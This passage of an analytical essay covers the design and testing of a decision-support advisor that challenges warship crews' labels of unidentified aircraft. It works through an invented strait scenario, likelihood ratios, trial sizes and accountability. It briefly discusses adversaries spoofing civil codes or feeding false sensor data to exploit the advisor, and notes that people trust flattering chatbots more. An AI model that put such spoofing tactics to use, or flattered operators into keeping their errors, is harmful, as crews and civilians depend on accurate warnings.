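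Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) write in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that people accept 60 to 80% of recommendations even when these are demonstrably wrong. The experiment by Kahn and colleagues shows that this range does not hold for every task, although cadets with a clear image and their own answer may have been unusually hard to mislead.

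Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. That is 229 of the 516 trials, and only about half of the 516 can have contained correct advice, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct answers. More likely, the count includes trials in which the cadet was already right and had no reason to switch. The experiment therefore does not show how often cadets resisted a justified challenge.

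The study cannot show amplification either, because nothing in the instructions led cadets to expect an enemy and the published results do not include their confidence before and after the advice. One finding is still useful to a designer. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the advisor was described as extensively tested as when testing was described as still under way, so they did consider how far to trust it.

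### An unidentified aircraft, second by second

Suppose a warship is escorting a tanker through a strait, and intelligence has warned of an air attack. Radar picks up an aircraft 40 miles away, flying towards the ship at six miles a minute. The captain plans to decide at 20 miles whether to fire, so the crew has 200 seconds. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Time | Distance | What happens | What the advisor does |
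|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 40 miles | The aircraft appears at 8,000 feet, shortly after leaving an airfield that airliners and fighters share | Starts to assess the sensor data |
| 10 seconds | 39 miles | The crew sends a radio warning and gets no answer | Stores its first assessment: an airliner and an attack aircraft are about equally likely |
| 15 seconds | 38.5 miles | An officer labels the track "attack aircraft" | Stores the label where the assessing program cannot read it, compares the two and shows nothing |
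| 60 seconds | 34 miles | The aircraft has climbed steadily to 10,000 feet and sends a civil code | Finds that the climb fits the label worst, and that the conflict is now strong enough to mention |
| 62 seconds | 33.8 miles | The officer sees one line beside the track | Shows "Steady climb, civil code 2417. Ask air control whose code." |
| 75 seconds | 32.5 miles | The officer calls the civil control centre | Adds nothing |
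| 115 seconds | 28.5 miles | The centre names an airliner, and its position matches | Removes the line once the officer changes the label |

The assessing program takes its data straight from the sensors, because a crew member's report may already reflect what the crew expects. It also stores where each signal came from, which would have exposed the false military code aboard the Vincennes. Ordinary statistical software can compare speed, altitude and signals with those of known aircraft, so the program doesn't have to be a language model.

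To find the observation that fits worst, the software compares how likely each one would be under the crew's label and under the best alternative:

| Observation | Chance if it is an attack aircraft | Chance if it is an airliner | How many times likelier for an airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not answer the radio | 90% | 80% | 0.9 |
| Flies towards the ship | 90% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Sends only a civil code | 40% | 90% | 2.3 |
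| Climbs steadily for a minute | 10% | 80% | 8 |

The climb is the strongest reason for doubt, but the code points to a better check, so the message includes both. At 15 seconds the climb meant little, because almost any aircraft climbs after take-off. If the observations are independent, together they move the odds from even to more than 10 to 1 in favour of an airliner.

The advisor should decide whether to challenge the crew based on its record in trials rather than that figure, because its own estimates may be overconfident. Suppose crews were wrong in 40% of the trials where the software found a conflict this strong. If a challenge corrects half of the wrong crews and misleads 5% of the right ones, it prevents an average of 0.20 mistakes and causes 0.03. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the challenge is worth making unless the delay does more than 17% as much harm as a mistake.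 Here the crew still has more than two minutes, so the delay does little harm.

The officer needs about 60 seconds to read the line, call the centre and get an answer. After 140 seconds, when the aircraft is 26 miles away, there is too little time for the call, so the advisor raises no new challenge that depends on it. If the officer had applied the label at 170 seconds, the line would have stayed empty, but an arrow beside the track would still have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

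A crew will come to read an empty line as agreement, so the advisor should display "not assessed" when it has too little data or time.

An enemy who knows how the advisor works could also exploit it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that adversaries may feed such systems false sensor data. An attacker can easily send a civil code, and the resulting challenge might give the attacker an extra 30 seconds. A steady climb is harder to fake without giving up a low approach, so it deserves more weight. Because an attacker could copy a real airliner's code, the officer has to compare the position the control centre gives with the radar track.

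The advisor must also challenge the expectation that an aircraft is harmless. If the crew had labelled the aircraft "airliner" and it had descended and switched on a targeting radar, the advisor would have had to challenge that label just as readily.

### Which choices have evidence behind them

| Design choice | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the crew's label from the assessing program | Physicians' answers pulled the model's answers towards them in the trial by Everett and colleagues | Well supported, though mostly in medicine |
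| Use the label as the operator's answer | In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, answering first reduced reliance on poor advice but took longer. The crew enters a label anyway | Reasonable |
| Point to the observation that fits worst | In two experiments, analysts recognised contrary evidence but gave it too little weight | Indirect support; nobody has compared one observation with a full list |
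| Show one line instead of an argument | Much of AI's persuasive advantage came from sending more text faster, according to Hackenburg and colleagues | Indirect support |
| Name one check | Checklists survive stress fairly well, but a list of points to research did not help the participants of Recchia and colleagues | Mixed; depends on whether the check can settle the question |
| Apply a threshold | The arithmetic is simple, but the rates and harms are guesses | Judgement until a trial supplies the rates |
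| Stay silent near the deadline | Patriot officers sometimes gave the latest information too much weight | Mostly judgement |
| Display "not assessed" | None | Judgement alone |

The choice to stay silent is the most debatable. With 20 seconds left, one word might save an airliner, and firing is irreversible. But if the aircraft is an attacker, the same word might lead to the loss of the ship, and the crew could not check which it was. A navy might reasonably allow late challenges from software that had proved very accurate in such cases, just as a pilot in a stall may need a command.

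### Testing it on experienced officers

Before any officer uses the advisor, its developers should run the flip test with recorded tracks and opposite labels. The assessment should not change, because the program is not supposed to see the label. Any change would mean the crew's view is reaching the program by another route, such as a typed note or the ship's own manoeuvres.

The trial itself needs officers who have done the job, since novices may not have the expectations that cause the problem. Each officer would face scenarios of four kinds:

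| What the briefing suggests | The aircraft is an airliner | The aircraft is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An attack is likely | False expectation, as on the Vincennes | True expectation |
| Only civil traffic is likely | True expectation | False expectation, as on the Stark |

The two scenarios in each row should look the same until the officer has labelled the track, after which the evidence diverges. The matching scenario would show whether officers had merely become slower to call anything hostile, a possibility the Newport trial did not rule out.

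Tests of the advisor must not pause the clock or ask officers for contrary evidence, both of which happened in the Navy's trials of critical-thinking training. Officers should also have other aircraft to track, and sometimes a colleague should confidently give them a scripted false report.

One group would work without an advisor and a second with the advisor described above. A third would use the same software, except that the assessing program could see the officer's label, to measure how much protection hiding the label provides. A fourth would see only "Check this track", to test whether the evidence in the advisor's message matters or any interruption would have the same effect.

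During testing, the advisor also has to make the same kinds of errors, at the same rate, as its developers expect in service. It should occasionally challenge a correct label or fail to challenge an incorrect one. Researchers could tell officers how often it errs, since officers would learn this in training, but not when it is wrong.

A trial like this needs more people than the Navy's display experiment, which had eight teams. Suppose officers without an advisor correct 40% of their wrong assessments, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60%. The usual formula, for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, gives

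n ≈ 7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

wrong assessments per group. If each officer forms three, that is about 31 officers. But one officer's decisions tend to be alike, and with a correlation of 0.2 between them the number rises to about 44. Three groups would need some 130 officers.

### How to score the results

Researchers should compare each officer's label just before any challenge with the final decision, and record the officer's confidence at both points on a scale from 0 to 100, which the officer could enter with a single tap. They should also record how long the officer took to change the label after the contrary evidence appeared.

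They then have to report four rates separately: the share of right assessments that officers kept after a false challenge, the share they kept when the advisor was silent, the share of wrong assessments they corrected after a challenge, and the share they corrected when the advisor was silent. The last rate is easy to overlook. If officers correct 40% of their errors in a scenario without an advisor, but only 25% when they have an advisor that misses the error, the advisor's silence has made them less vigilant.

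Average accuracy can hide this kind of harm. In the invented results below, each group made 200 assessments, of which 140 were initially right and 60 wrong.

| | No advisor | Advisor that sees the label | Advisor that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right assessments kept, out of 140 | 126 | 138 | 124 |
| Wrong assessments corrected, out of 60 | 24 | 12 | 40 |
| Right at the end, out of 200 | 150 | 150 | 164 |
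| Average confidence in the remaining errors | 65 | 85 | 60 |

The first two groups are equally accurate overall, at 75%. But the advisor that sees the label halved the number of errors that officers corrected and made them much surer of the errors that remained. It offset this loss by reassuring officers who were right, so the average did not change. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the advisor had no effect.

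Officers' confidence should rise when a good advisor agrees with them, so researchers need to compare that confidence with how often the officers are right. Suppose officers are 70% confident before the advisor agrees and 90% confident afterwards. If they are right in 75% of those cases, their confidence should have risen to 75% at most, and they are now 15 points too confident. Researchers can also calculate sensitivity and decision threshold to distinguish better judgement from greater caution.

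Operator satisfaction is even less informative. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted affirming chatbots more. An officer whose mistake is never discovered also has no reason to complain about the advisor that confirmed it.

Some of the bills before Congress would require the wrong tests. According to Just Security, Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that AI-enabled systems make no more errors than trained operators. A system could meet that standard and still make operators worse at correcting their own errors. Senator Adam Schiff's bill comes closer to the right test, because it calls for testing how people and machines interact in realistic settings with civilians present.

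### What a short trial would miss

About half of the trial's scenarios contain a false expectation, whereas at sea perhaps one label in 100 is wrong. Suppose the advisor challenges 80% of wrong labels and 5% of right ones. If half the labels in the trial are wrong, 94% of its challenges there are justified, compared with only 14% at sea. An officer who learned to trust the advisor in the simulator would soon find aboard ship that most of its challenges were mistaken, and might stop reading them.

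The threshold for making a challenge would also be wrong. With the correction rates from the aircraft example, a challenge in the trial would be worth making if the delay did less than about 47% as much harm as a mistake. At sea, the limit would be about 3%. Developers could get realistic figures by first running the advisor aboard ships without showing its output to the crew, and recording the challenges it would have made. Even then, many suspicious aircraft fly away, so the crew would not always learn whether their judgment or the advisor's had been right.

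Officers might also work around the advisor. If it challenges definite labels, a busy crew may leave tracks marked "unknown" and tell each other aloud what they think the tracks are. The advisor would have nothing to compare with its own assessment, and its records would show fewer conflicts even if the crew's judgement had not improved. A navy could watch for this by checking whether vague labels become more common after it introduces the advisor.

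Officers may also stop looking for contrary evidence because the software does it for them. Hou and colleagues cite research showing that people who monitor an automated system notice its failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves. A two-day trial is unlikely to detect such a change, so a navy would have to test the same officers again after several months, including in scenarios where the advisor is off. Liang notes that the Senate committee's draft would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects essential skills.

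### When the captain overrules the advisor

The captain remains responsible for the decision, but a logged challenge changes how others will judge it. If the aircraft was an airliner, investigators will read that the advisor warned of a steady climb 138 seconds before the captain had to decide. They may not see that most of the advisor's previous challenges were wrong. A captain who foresees this may defer to the advisor to avoid blame, and false challenges would then do more harm.

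Investigators should therefore judge an overruled challenge by its content, how much time the captain had, and how reliable such challenges had been. If only 14% had been justified, overruling one without a check would usually be the right decision. Skipping a 50-second check with two minutes left would be harder to defend.

This problem can also arise with warnings that don't come from AI. During the war with Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab. Just Security cites reports that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, though by July the Pentagon had not published its investigation and nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. If the reports are right, it would matter who saw the warnings and whether they contained anything the commanders could check.

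Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one named person to be accountable for each attack that involves AI recommendations, and Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to record their reasoning. For this advisor, the record should also include the working assessment before the challenge, any challenge the advisor withheld for lack of time, and the threshold in force. The Senate committee's draft would preserve the software's logic but, as Liang describes it, includes nothing about what the operator believed beforehand.

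Someone ashore, not the captain, sets that threshold by deciding how many false challenges a crew should tolerate to catch one more mistake. If the advisor stays silent about a wrong label because the threshold is too high, that person is partly responsible.
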